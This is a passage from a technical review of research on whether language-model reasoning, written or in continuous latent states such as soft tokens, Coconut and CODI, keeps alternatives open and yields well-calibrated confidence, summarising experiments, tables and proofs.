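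Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found the same split in text models in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They set tasks with long answers that a program can check item by item, such as multiplying matrices, and compared models that differed only in a reasoning prompt or reasoning training. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78% and cut calibration error by 61%, both in relative terms, but AUROC fell by 23%. In their statistical analysis, higher accuracy explained the whole gain in calibration, and reasoning itself made no detectable further contribution. Before measuring calibration, they also rescaled confidence using a separate set of labelled answers. This can remove general overconfidence, and may be why their calibration results look better than those of Fu and colleagues.

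Two results count against the explanation that reasoning lowers discrimination by correcting the easy mistakes and leaving the ones that are hard to detect, without distorting the model's confidence. In the masking test on OK-VQA, the ranking recovered even though the answers, and so the mistakes, were the same with and without the mask. On MathVista, agreement ranked the model's answers after reasoning better than either signal had before it, so the remaining mistakes were detectable.

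### A model's own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which predates today's reasoning models, offers a theoretical explanation of why a model would trust its own text. It argues that a model that learns to predict sequences from records of an expert's actions, and then produces actions itself, will mistake its own actions for evidence about the world.

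The paper's simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer from that choice that the prize is there.

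Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no information, so it picks box 1 at random. It then treats this choice just as it would treat the expert's:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain of winning, and it would have been equally certain with box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written "do", which carries no information about where the prize was:

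P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

The error can build up over time. Another example uses five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best one 60% of the time. A model that starts with no preference gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it plays machine 3 and counts this as the expert's choice, it raises machine 3's chance to 60% before seeing any payout. In one simulated run, the model played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. Only one of three such runs settled on the best machine, compared with all three when the model treated its actions as interventions.

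*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text. A model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell". In human text, a named author is good evidence, because people usually have some reason for naming one. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and becomes more confident in it.

Some experiments fit this account. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and later asked for a final answer. In between, they gave it supporting advice, opposing advice or none. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when they hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they left it visible. With the first answer visible and no advice, it never changed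 its answer, although the first answer contained no information that the model couldn't work out again from the question.

Amit and colleagues added mistakes to a model's partly finished answers in a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. This made later letters more likely to be wrong, even though each correct letter depends only on the input, not on earlier output. The model may treat the mistakes as signs of a careless writer and continue in the same style.

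### Where the analogy is weak

The delusion depends on the original writers having known something that isn't available to the model. A mathematical problem usually involves no such hidden information. The step "7 × 13 = 91" is equally good evidence whether a mathematician or the model wrote it, and a model that ignored its own steps would lose the benefit of reasoning. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears when nothing relevant is hidden and shrinks when the observations are informative. Their theory therefore suits guessed facts and ambiguous images better than worked mathematics, but the loss of ranking quality on MathVista was also large.

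A model can also assign high probability to an answer token without believing the answer. A model whose internal states still favour Canberra would predict "Sydney" after "the capital must therefore be Sydney", because writers rarely contradict themselves in the next line. To show that the model has taken its own words as evidence, the mistake would have to affect other judgements, such as where it places Australia's parliament. The self-reports that Welch and colleagues collected showed no systematic inflation, but they don't settle this because the request for them included the question, the image and the answer but not the reasoning trace.

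Ortega and colleagues describe a model that has only learned to predict other people's text, whereas reasoning models also train on their own output. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind eliminates the delusion in the limit. Welch and colleagues mostly found more inflated answer-token probabilities in reasoning-trained models, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which is about choosing good actions. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for keeping uncertainty in the answer tokens once the trace has reached a conclusion.

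Models with such training also seem to distinguish their own text from text written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that these models' next-token entropy is three to four times lower on text they wrote themselves. The paper traces part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, which is usually low for a model's own tokens. This lower entropy could make an answer look more certain whatever the trace contains. The mechanism differs from the one in the box example, where the model treats its own choice exactly as it would treat the expert's.

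## Do continuous states keep open the possibilities that words close?

If a model grows too certain because writing out its reasoning commits it to one route, it might do better to reason without choosing words. In the earlier example with two routes, the model's overall probability for A was 60%, but it rose to 95% once the text had taken route 1. A system that carried both routes forward could keep A at 60%. Many papers that introduce continuous reasoning methods claim this advantage. A language model can carry several options in one vector, but most of the trained models researchers have tested either follow a single option or make little use of the vector.

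### Soft tokens, Coconut and CODI

In written reasoning, the next input is e_k, the embedding of the chosen token k. *Soft Thinking* (2025) replaces it with a soft token:

ẽ = Σ p_k e_k

Here p_k is the probability the model just assigned to token k. If it gives "add" 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. The method works on existing models without further training, and the paper claims that it lets them implicitly explore several reasoning paths in parallel.

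*SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this claim. p(a|x) is a sum over far too many possible traces to compute, but a system can approximate it by replacing the sum over tokens at each step with one soft token. If f(e) is the probability of answer A after the model has read input e, averaging over separate runs gives Σ p_k f(e_k), while a soft token gives f(Σ p_k e_k). The two are guaranteed to match only if f is linear, and language models aren't linear. If a single word decides the route in the example, the average over runs is 0.60. But if the model responds to the mixture as if it held only the larger component, the soft token gives 0.95, the same as picking the likelier word.

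Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", bypasses the vocabulary altogether. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, feed the last hidden state back as the next input. If the question ends at position i, the model's inputs are

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

until it switches back to words for the answer. A hidden state doesn't have to be a mixture of embeddings, so the model has to learn to use it. Training starts from written traces and removes them in stages. At stage k, continuous steps replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the text that remains. Nothing in the training objective specifies what a continuous step should contain.

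*CODI* (2025) also feeds hidden states back, but trains the same model jointly as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and a student that reasons in continuous steps. The loss is αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD, where the last term pulls the student's hidden state at a key token towards the teacher's.

Hao and colleagues support their claim with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. A puzzle lists facts such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories Alex belongs to. The researchers made the model switch back to words after one or two continuous steps and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, after one step, "lempus" was the most likely of four candidates, with a probability of 0.33. After two steps, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus". Hao and colleagues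 compare this to breadth-first search, which follows every branch one level at a time. If the model had written "lempus" as its first step, it would have had to continue from there.

### What one vector can hold

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a search is possible. Their task is to decide which of two points can be reached from a starting point in a network of one-way links. They construct a two-layer model whose state after c steps is

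t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

where V_c is the set of points reachable within c steps, |V_c| is its size, and the sum adds the embeddings u_v of all of them.

Suppose the links are S→K, S→L, K→M and L→N, and the question is whether S leads to N or to Z. The state starts as the embedding of S. After one step it is (S + K + L)/√3, and after two it is (S + K + L + M + N)/√5. The embeddings in the construction are at right angles to one another, so the state's dot product with N is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and its dot product with Z is 0. The model therefore answers N. If the model reasoned in writing and chose K first, it would reach a dead end at M and have to go back.

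At each step, the first of the two layers copies the two ends of every link onto a marker in the prompt. In the second layer, the current state attends to each link that starts from a point it already contains, and adds the point at the other end. A filter then removes stray components and evens out the weights.

The number of continuous steps needed is the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points, which is always less than the number of points n. The best known method for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning needs that many. In their experiments, a two-layer model trained from scratch with continuous steps solved nearly all the puzzles. Written reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, while guessing would solve 50%. *Emergence of Superposition*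 (2025) uses the same task to study how training produces states that keep several possibilities open.

The mixture in this proof, however, represents what is reachable, not doubt. After two steps the state contains K, L, M and N with equal weight, because all four are reachable. These four facts are all true at once, whereas a model that is unsure about the capital of Australia has several options and only one can be right. The trained model's weights were less even. By the fourth step, attention to links on the correct path averaged 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all reachable links and 0.12 for unreachable ones. These weights rank the options by how promising they are, so they are closer to probabilities.

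Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, train a model on mixtures of rival options. They start from the premise that a vector can carry more information than a single token, and that it can carry more as its dimension grows. Their main task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A written trace lists the running totals −2, −3, 1. The continuous version learns to give equal weight to 2 and −2 at the first step, then to −3, −1, 1 and 3 at the second, and finally to choose 1.

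The training target for each running total is the share of possible sign choices that pass through it, so these weights behave like probabilities. But every choice counts equally, including those that lead to a bad total, and the weights don't measure which choice is right. In small models trained from scratch, this method solved 98.9% of problems, compared with 92.6% for Coconut, 84.9% for written reasoning and 68.4% for answering directly. Gozeten and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, averaging K sampled tokens at each step is as powerful as combining the results of K written traces.

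### Ordinary models follow the likeliest word

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether existing models use soft tokens to keep several options open. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems with ordinary tokens and with soft tokens. Every 50 steps they applied the logit lens, which converts hidden states from earlier layers into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The entropy of these probabilities should be higher with soft tokens if the model keeps several options open, but it was almost identical for both kinds of token at every layer tested and fell to near zero at the last layer.

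The two runs could have contained different reasoning, so the researchers also changed one token at a time. In the middle of a soft-token run, they replaced the current soft token with its most likely word and compared the hidden states that followed with and without the replacement. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.996.

The soft tokens explain much of this similarity. The average entropy of their weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens weighted 96% and 4%. The input was already nearly a single word, so the experiment can't show what the model would do with a more even mixture. Soft tokens with their normal weights didn't improve accuracy over ordinary tokens. In another run, the researchers gave the top three tokens equal weight. Accuracy fell from 97.1% with ordinary tokens to 94.0%, and the traces became about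 25% longer.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also finds that models given soft tokens rely mainly on the most likely word. Adding randomness to the mixture as a remedy improved results on eight benchmarks, but it also brings back some of the random choice that soft tokens were meant to avoid.

The few soft tokens that do mix several words often mix words when the choice between them doesn't affect the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that high-entropy predictions mostly involved punctuation and prepositions, and gave the example of a mixture of "(" and "{". With equal weights, this mixture has an entropy of 0.69 nats, almost four times the average. But either bracket can open the same expression, so preserving this entropy doesn't help an overseer judge how unsure the model is about the answer.

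The entropy of the next token can also be zero while the most important choice is still open. A model may be unsure whether to solve a problem by algebra or by trying numbers, but if both solutions start with the word "Let", a soft token at that position has no alternatives to mix. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel reasoning would have to combine whole strategies instead of single tokens.

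### Models trained to use continuous steps

Soft tokens are a kind of input that the model never saw in training. Coconut and CODI train the model on continuous inputs, so they are a fairer test of continuous reasoning. The simplest check is to remove the continuous steps from a trained model and see whether its answers get worse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this, as did Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. The table gives accuracy in percent. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

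| Model | Task | With continuous steps | Without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | ProsQA | 99.0 | 99.0 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| SmolLM2-135M, Coconut | ProsQA | 93.3 | 92.3 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0 | 97.8 | Aswal and colleagues |
| GPT-2, CODI | ProsQA | 80.0 | 80.0 | Aswal and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Coconut | Arithmetic | 35.7 | 7.7 | Aswal and colleagues |
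| GPT-2, CODI | Arithmetic | 41.8 | 25.6 | Aswal and colleagues |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5 | 13.8 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 91.2 | 34.1 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require search, yet the pretrained models solve it just as well without the continuous steps meant to do the searching. To find out why, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2's continuous steps. In a model with written reasoning, the next correct link dominated at each step, and the final answer dominated only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer dominated from the start. The Coconut model apparently works out the answer while reading the question and then copies it from step to step. There may be exceptions, since the model answered 17 of 500 test questions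 correctly only with its continuous steps.

Hao and colleagues' original Coconut model scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. But a model given the same staged training without continuous steps scored 95.5%, and one with a fixed "pause" token in their place scored 96.6%, so most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning came from the training schedule. The continuous steps did help on arithmetic, where Coconut scored 34.1% and these two controls scored 21.6% and 24.1%, but written reasoning scored 42.9%.

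Aswal and colleagues used the pause-token control to test the evidence for breadth-first search. They repeated the measurement that had produced the "lempus" example and found the same pattern in the pause-token model, which feeds no hidden states back. When they kept the feedback but randomly mixed material from other stages into each training stage, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore can't show that feeding back hidden states produces a search.

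Their arithmetic results fit the claim about superposition just as poorly. In these models, the continuous steps clearly affect the answers in arithmetic, more than in the other tasks. But they also hold the fewest alternatives there, and a single step rarely contains more than one intermediate result.

Removing a step is an imperfect test, because a model may use the step when it is there and switch to another method when it isn't. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran the model on one question and inserted hidden states from a second question, to see which states restored the second question's answer. On ProsQA, the states at the words of the question restored a great deal, but the continuous steps had no such effect. On arithmetic, inserting all the continuous steps together worked best for both Coconut and CODI.

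They also found directions within the ProsQA steps that, when amplified, changed the answer more often than random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of continuous steps is a matter of degree. But they amplified some directions as much as a hundredfold, so the result is stronger evidence that the steps can influence the answer than that they normally do.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) took larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and swapped their reasoning between different questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With written reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut's continuous steps, it went from 60.9% to 61.0%, although 17.9% of the answers changed. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained the models' reasoning on logic puzzles, so the models may never have learned to store anything useful for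 an exam in the continuous steps.

### Why the alternatives disappear

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Predicting the next token rewards a model for putting its probability on the one token that came next. To test this, they gave equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens to Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training. In the finished model, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers regardless of how many tokens the mixture contained. Entropy stayed high in a copy with random weights, and it fell gradually across the training checkpoints.

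A mixture of random tokens has no sensible continuation, so this experiment is weak evidence of how a model handles two reasonable options. The middle layers may still hold the alternatives even when the last layer's prediction is sharp. But only the last layer matters for these methods, because Coconut feeds back its hidden state and soft tokens take their weights from its output. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that training GPT-2 with Coconut didn't remove the drop.

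Pretraining can't be the whole explanation. A small model trained from scratch, first on written traces and then on continuous steps, still assigned substantial probability to rival options at intermediate steps. The models trained from scratch also had an easier version of the task, with only 40 symbols, and were trained differently, to give the next point on the path after each number of continuous steps. Either difference could explain part of their success.

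The recipe probably also explains why the two-layer model scores only 13.8% without its continuous steps, when guessing between the two options would score 50%. Without the steps, it may output a point near the start of the path instead of either option. The drop therefore shows that the model depends on the steps, but not how much of its reasoning they contain.

Training can also leave continuous steps unused. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) analyses this in models that reason about images. Training that checks only the text can't distinguish an answer that used the continuous state from one that bypassed it. Once the output no longer depends on the state, training does little to improve the state, so the problem persists. In this case, the mutual information between the state and the output, given everything else available to the model, is close to zero.

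Spare capacity alone doesn't produce the shortcut. A twelve-layer model can do more in one pass and has less need of extra steps, but the one trained from scratch still fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without them. It is less clear whether that model holds several options. On three-step puzzles, the logit lens showed the final answer early in the eight- and twelve-layer models, with no sign of the intermediate points.

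Width, the number of dimensions in each vector, mattered more than depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million parameters each. A model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0% with continuous steps and 30.9% without. For a model with twelve layers and 320 dimensions, the scores were 72.4% and 70.0%, so continuous steps barely helped. This fits the theory, in which each option needs its own direction in the vector. Gozeten and colleagues found a similar limit. With 24 dimensions, training on all 16 sign choices gave 96.6% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for training on one. With 16 dimensions, both training methods gave about 55%.

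### Training on mixtures

If ordinary training lets the alternatives disappear, researchers can directly specify what each continuous step should contain. Gozeten and colleagues do this with their running totals, and *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to written traces. It cuts a trace into short spans and trains each continuous step to predict a weighted mixture of the tokens in one span. Each token has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it, so the mixture also records the tokens' order.

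In a search problem, a span can list every option still open, and the continuous step then represents them all at once. MUX solved 99.6% of the problems with plus and minus signs, slightly more than the method of Gozeten and colleagues. It also scored 88.7% on a card game in which the player must decide whether a hand can make 24, compared with 84.3% for written reasoning. The number of continuous steps equalled the depth of the search, so a model that followed one option at a time couldn't have covered them all. This is good evidence that training can sustain superposition, but the comparison didn't include a model with the same training targets and no feedback, which is the control that undermined the evidence for Coconut.

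Suleymanzade and colleagues also report the best results of any continuous method in all 32 of their mathematics tests. But their mixtures contain consecutive tokens of a single trace. For the calculation "5+3=8", the five tokens have weights of about 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, which gives an entropy of 1.6 nats. That is almost nine times the entropy of an average soft token in QwQ-32B, although the calculation involves no doubt. The entropy of such a step reflects the length of the calculation, so an overseer could not use it to measure uncertainty.

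### More possible answers, but no better vote

The best evidence that continuous steps keep more possibilities open on ordinary problems comes from Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* They used GPT-2 with an improved version of Coconut that continues to train on the earlier stages. On each arithmetic problem, the model took one to five continuous steps and then finished in words, using random sampling, and this was repeated 100 times. For comparison, a model wrote the same number of steps in words, always choosing the most likely ones, before sampling the rest. The table shows the average number of different final answers across the 100 runs, how often at least one was right, and how often the most common one was right.

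| Steps before sampling | Different answers | At least one right | Most common right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 continuous | 28.4 | 82.3% | 44.2% |
| 1 written | 9.3 | 62.2% | 44.1% |
| 5 continuous | 15.8 | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| 5 written | 1.4 | 44.1% | 43.6% |

Continuous steps leave more answers open than steps in words do, including more correct ones. The number of open answers still shrinks with every step, whereas a full breadth-first search would keep adding branches. Cui and colleagues call this narrowing implicit pruning.

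However, the comparison favours continuous steps because every run in the written condition starts from the same trace. As the earlier split of entropy showed, a single trace misses the uncertainty that would appear as differences between traces. The results show that continuous steps keep more possibilities open than one written trace, but they don't show that continuous steps keep more open than 100 independent traces.

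Some of the extra variety is probably error. After one continuous step, the runs produced an average of 19 different next steps, and few grade-school problems have 19 sensible ways to continue. The most common answer was no more accurate than with written reasoning, and was less accurate after five steps. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the capacity to keep many candidates and still pick the right one.

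They also propose that methods that tie each continuous step closely to a written one should rely less on shortcuts but keep fewer options open. With GPT-2, the most closely tied method, CoLaR, produced only 3.2 different answers per problem. But with a larger Llama model, CoLaR produced 7.6 and the loosely trained CODI produced 6.4, so this trade-off may not be general.

A wide spread of answers may still reflect an appropriate level of doubt, since a model that is right about 40% of the time should be unsure. Checking this requires comparing the share of runs that give each answer with how often that answer is right.

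## Are answers reached through continuous states better calibrated?

No one seems to have published a test of whether continuous reasoning makes a model better calibrated. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model, one to reason in text and the other in continuous steps, and comparing each copy's confidence with its accuracy on the same questions. Papers on continuous reasoning mostly report accuracy, and some use "calibration" in another sense. For example, *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for adjusting a model's continuous steps to make them more consistent with one another.

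Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect better calibration. Training with continuous steps can preserve more of a model's original spread of probabilities, but nobody has shown that this spread matches the model's accuracy. Published vote counts imply that one small model that reasons in continuous states is severely overconfident.

### Training with noisy soft tokens

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, so it needs attempts that differ. In written reasoning, random word choices make them differ. Soft tokens involve no random choice, so every attempt at a question would be the same. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding noise to each soft token:

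ẽ = Σ p_k e_k + σε

Here ε is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is 0.33 times the root-mean-square norm of the token embeddings. Because the noise has a known distribution, the researchers can compute how probable each attempt was and make the rewarded ones more likely.

They trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem. They also trained versions with ordinary tokens and with "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost exactly the embedding of the most likely word, plus the same noise. The table shows the smaller Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, after training on the same kind of problem. All four versions reasoned in ordinary text during the test.

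| Training | One attempt, likeliest words | One attempt, sampled words | At least one right in 32 sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 45.0 | 96.8 |
| Ordinary tokens | 75.9 | 74.3 | 94.1 |
| Fuzzy tokens | 76.7 | 66.4 | 97.4 |
| Soft tokens | 77.2 | 70.6 | 97.9 |

When the models chose the most likely word at each step, the three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy on one attempt. Over 32 attempts, soft and fuzzy training did better than the third kind. The advantage was clearest for the Llama models and small or absent for Qwen.

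There are two reasons to doubt that this advantage comes from continuous states. Fuzzy tokens gave most of the gain even though they keep almost no information about words other than the most likely one, so the noise probably matters more than the mixture of words. The best results also came from using ordinary text at test time. When the soft-trained model in the table used noisy soft tokens in testing as well as training, its success within 32 attempts fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

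Success within 32 attempts doesn't measure calibration, because a model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once.

### Why preserved entropy is not calibration

Butt and colleagues also measured next-token entropy along the trace. When the untrained Llama models sampled their words, entropy rose steeply as the trace went on. Training with ordinary tokens removed most of this rise, while soft and fuzzy training left the entropy profile roughly unchanged. The researchers suggest that ordinary training makes the model overconfident.

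The pattern was similar on three benchmarks unrelated to the training, HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), ARC (school science questions) and MMLU. Ordinary training reduced the probability of the right answer, although accuracy hardly changed. On ARC, the larger Llama model's typical probability for each token of the right answer was 6.0% before training, 4.4% after ordinary training and 6.0% after soft training (losses of 2.82, 3.13 and 2.82 nats per token). The differences on HellaSwag were much smaller. On MMLU they were large only for Qwen, and fuzzy training preserved Qwen's probabilities better than soft training did.

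These results are consistent with the suggestion of overconfidence, but they don't establish it. The loss is computed only on the right answer, and if the wrong options became less probable by the same factor as the right one, the model's confidence among the options would stay the same.

Entropy along the trace is an even less direct measure of calibration, because much of it reflects uncertainty about wording. A model's confidence should also change when its accuracy does. Suppose a model gives its answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, the model becomes underconfident by 20 percentage points. In the table, ordinary training raised accuracy with sampled words from 45.0% to 74.3%, so at least some of the lost entropy may reflect an increase in confidence that the higher accuracy justified. The untrained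 model's high entropy may also reflect traces that went wrong, since the same model scored 71.4% when it used the most likely words.

### Choosing a word can correct an error

Discretization discards alternatives, but it can also remove mistakes by the same process. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) calls this a "discretization-reset". Suppose a correct calculation gives "12" a score of 4.0 and "13" a score of 2.0, and a small internal error changes these to 3.7 and 2.3. A model that writes the most likely token still writes "12", and the next step starts from the exact embedding of "12". A continuous step would instead pass the slightly wrong vector to the next step.

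To estimate how such errors grow, Zou and colleagues assume that each continuous step adds independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. They write L for the most that a step can stretch the distance between two states. After M steps, their formula for the expected squared error is

E‖E_M‖² = dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

If each step adds one unit of squared error (dσ² = 1), the total after six steps is 2.6 for L = 0.8, 6 for L = 1, and 18 for L = 1.2. When L is below 1, the total squared error levels off however many steps the model takes. The formula gives an upper limit, because most steps will stretch an error by less than the maximum.

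Zou and colleagues use this to explain why the original Coconut model did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K but better on ProsQA. They argue that arithmetic needs exact intermediate values, which noise corrupts, while keeping several options open helps with ProsQA's logic puzzles. Other results weaken both parts of this explanation. The control with pause tokens nearly matched Coconut on ProsQA without feeding back any hidden states. In tests by Aswal and colleagues, a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, which does feed hidden states back, did nearly as well as written reasoning on arithmetic.

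Zou and colleagues added noise to a model that reasons in text and to Coconut, which reasons in continuous states. The text model's accuracy stayed level until the noise passed a threshold, whereas Coconut's fell from the start. But they added the text model's noise just before it chose each token, and that choice can remove the noise. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) found Coconut more robust than Zou and colleagues did. When they replaced 20% of each continuous step with noise, the chance of at least one right answer in five runs fell only from 39.2% to 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues also found that targeted changes to Coconut's continuous steps had little effect. This robustness may only mean that Coconut's answers depend little on those steps, since the chance was still 12.6% when Wang, Vu and colleagues replaced the steps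 entirely with noise.

In text, the correction works reliably only if the software always picks the most likely token. With sampling, the error in the example lowers the probability of "12" from 88% to 80%, so the model writes "13" more often. A larger error can make "13" the most likely token, and the next step then starts from the wrong number, with no sign in the text that "12" was a close second.

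### Is written reasoning as certain as the theory assumes?

Zou and colleagues also claim that written reasoning explores poorly because it puts nearly all its probability on one next step. Their proof models the next-step probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and assumes a large total concentration κ. The result also requires almost all of that concentration to fall on one option, so the proof assumes the model's certainty. A large κ alone isn't enough, because with two options and a concentration of 500 on each, nearly every draw is close to 50/50.

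The justification given for the assumption is that models learn from single written traces. But if half the training traces solve a type of problem by algebra and half by trial and error, a model minimizes its loss by giving each approach a 50% probability.

The evidence on real models is mixed. QwQ-32B's very low average entropy, 0.18 nats, fits the assumption, but the rising entropy in the untrained Llama models doesn't. A model can also be certain at most steps without being certain of the answer, because a few uncertain steps can lead different runs to different answers. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a single trace and that sampling many traces restores exploration.

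They measure certainty by the probability of the most likely token, which they call the Symbolic Index. In Coconut it ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 on GSM8K and stayed below 0.6 on ProsQA, but their plots don't include the text model. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that small errors could easily change the model's choice, though they interpret it that way. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.4 and 600 others have 0.001 each, the model is far from switching to any of them. Low values don't show doubt about the answer either, because Coconut's training never specifies which token an intermediate continuous step should predict.

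One study suggests that models reasoning with soft tokens can even be more confident when they end up wrong. In *ThinkRouter*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on hard science questions and programming tasks. In most cases, traces that ended in wrong answers had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than traces that ended in right ones. The researchers conjecture that mixing incompatible options adds noise, which builds up until the model commits to a poorly supported conclusion. They measured only soft tokens, so written reasoning may have the same fault.

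The proposed remedy is to use a soft token only when the likeliest token's probability is above a threshold, and to sample an ordinary word otherwise. This means the method avoids soft tokens at uncertain steps, where keeping several options open should help most. On mathematics and science questions, it beat soft tokens alone by 5.6 to 13.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Switching between soft tokens and sampled words at random also beat soft tokens alone in most cases, so some of the gain probably comes from sampling some words, regardless of when.

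*DLaR* (2026) uses the same probability, together with entropy, to set how much noise to add at each continuous step. If confidence tends to be higher during reasoning that leads to wrong answers, such a method may add too little noise where exploration would help most.

### When every run gives the same answer

Coconut's continuous steps contain no random choice, so the same question always produces the same vectors. If the model then writes the most likely answer, every run gives the same answer, and agreement is 100% whether that answer is right or wrong. Sampling the words of the answer adds some variation, but every sample still follows from the same reasoning.

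This removes agreement, which was usually the best-calibrated signal in written reasoning. Welch and colleagues compared the calibration of answer-token probability, agreement and the models' judgements of their own answers. Answer-token probability had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset when models answered directly, but agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 when they reasoned in writing.

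In principle, an overseer could judge a model's uncertainty without checking whether repeated runs agree. If the trace never varies, all of the uncertainty is in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. One run would then be enough, but only if those probabilities match the model's accuracy.

Hidden states might also be used to estimate a model's uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) used probes on a small Qwen model to predict how much its sampled answers would vary in meaning. A second component given this signal could estimate the first model's uncertainty better than one given the answer, a score or a written statement of doubt. However, the probes are trained on labels that measure variation between answers, and a fully deterministic model produces no such variation.

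### Restoring variation with dropout and noise

Wang and colleagues restored variation with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Dropout normally runs only during training, but they left it on during the six continuous steps of a GPT-2 Coconut model and turned it off while the model wrote its answer. The table shows results on GSM8K.

| Runs | Different answers | At least one right | Most common answer right | Most probable answer right |
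|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 38.7% | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| 8 | 2.2 | 41.0% | 31.2% | 29.9% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 44.4% | 32.2% | 30.7% |

Extra runs often produced a correct answer, but neither votes nor probabilities helped to identify it. Wang and colleagues conclude from the last column that Coconut is poorly calibrated. However, choosing among several answers to one question tests discrimination rather than calibration, because it depends only on how the answers rank.

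Their vote counts allow a rough check of calibration, though. Over 32 runs, the most common wrong answer received 15.88 votes on average. The winning answer always has at least as many votes as the most common wrong one, so its average share was at least 15.88/32, or about 50%, but it was right only 32% of the time.

The real gap is larger, because this minimum leaves out the extra votes on questions where the right answer won. The right answer received 9.84 votes on average. It appeared but lost on about 12% of questions, with at most half the votes each time, so most of its votes must have come from questions it won. Counting those votes puts the winner's average share at 67% or more, so an overseer who read vote share as a probability would overestimate accuracy by at least 34 percentage points.

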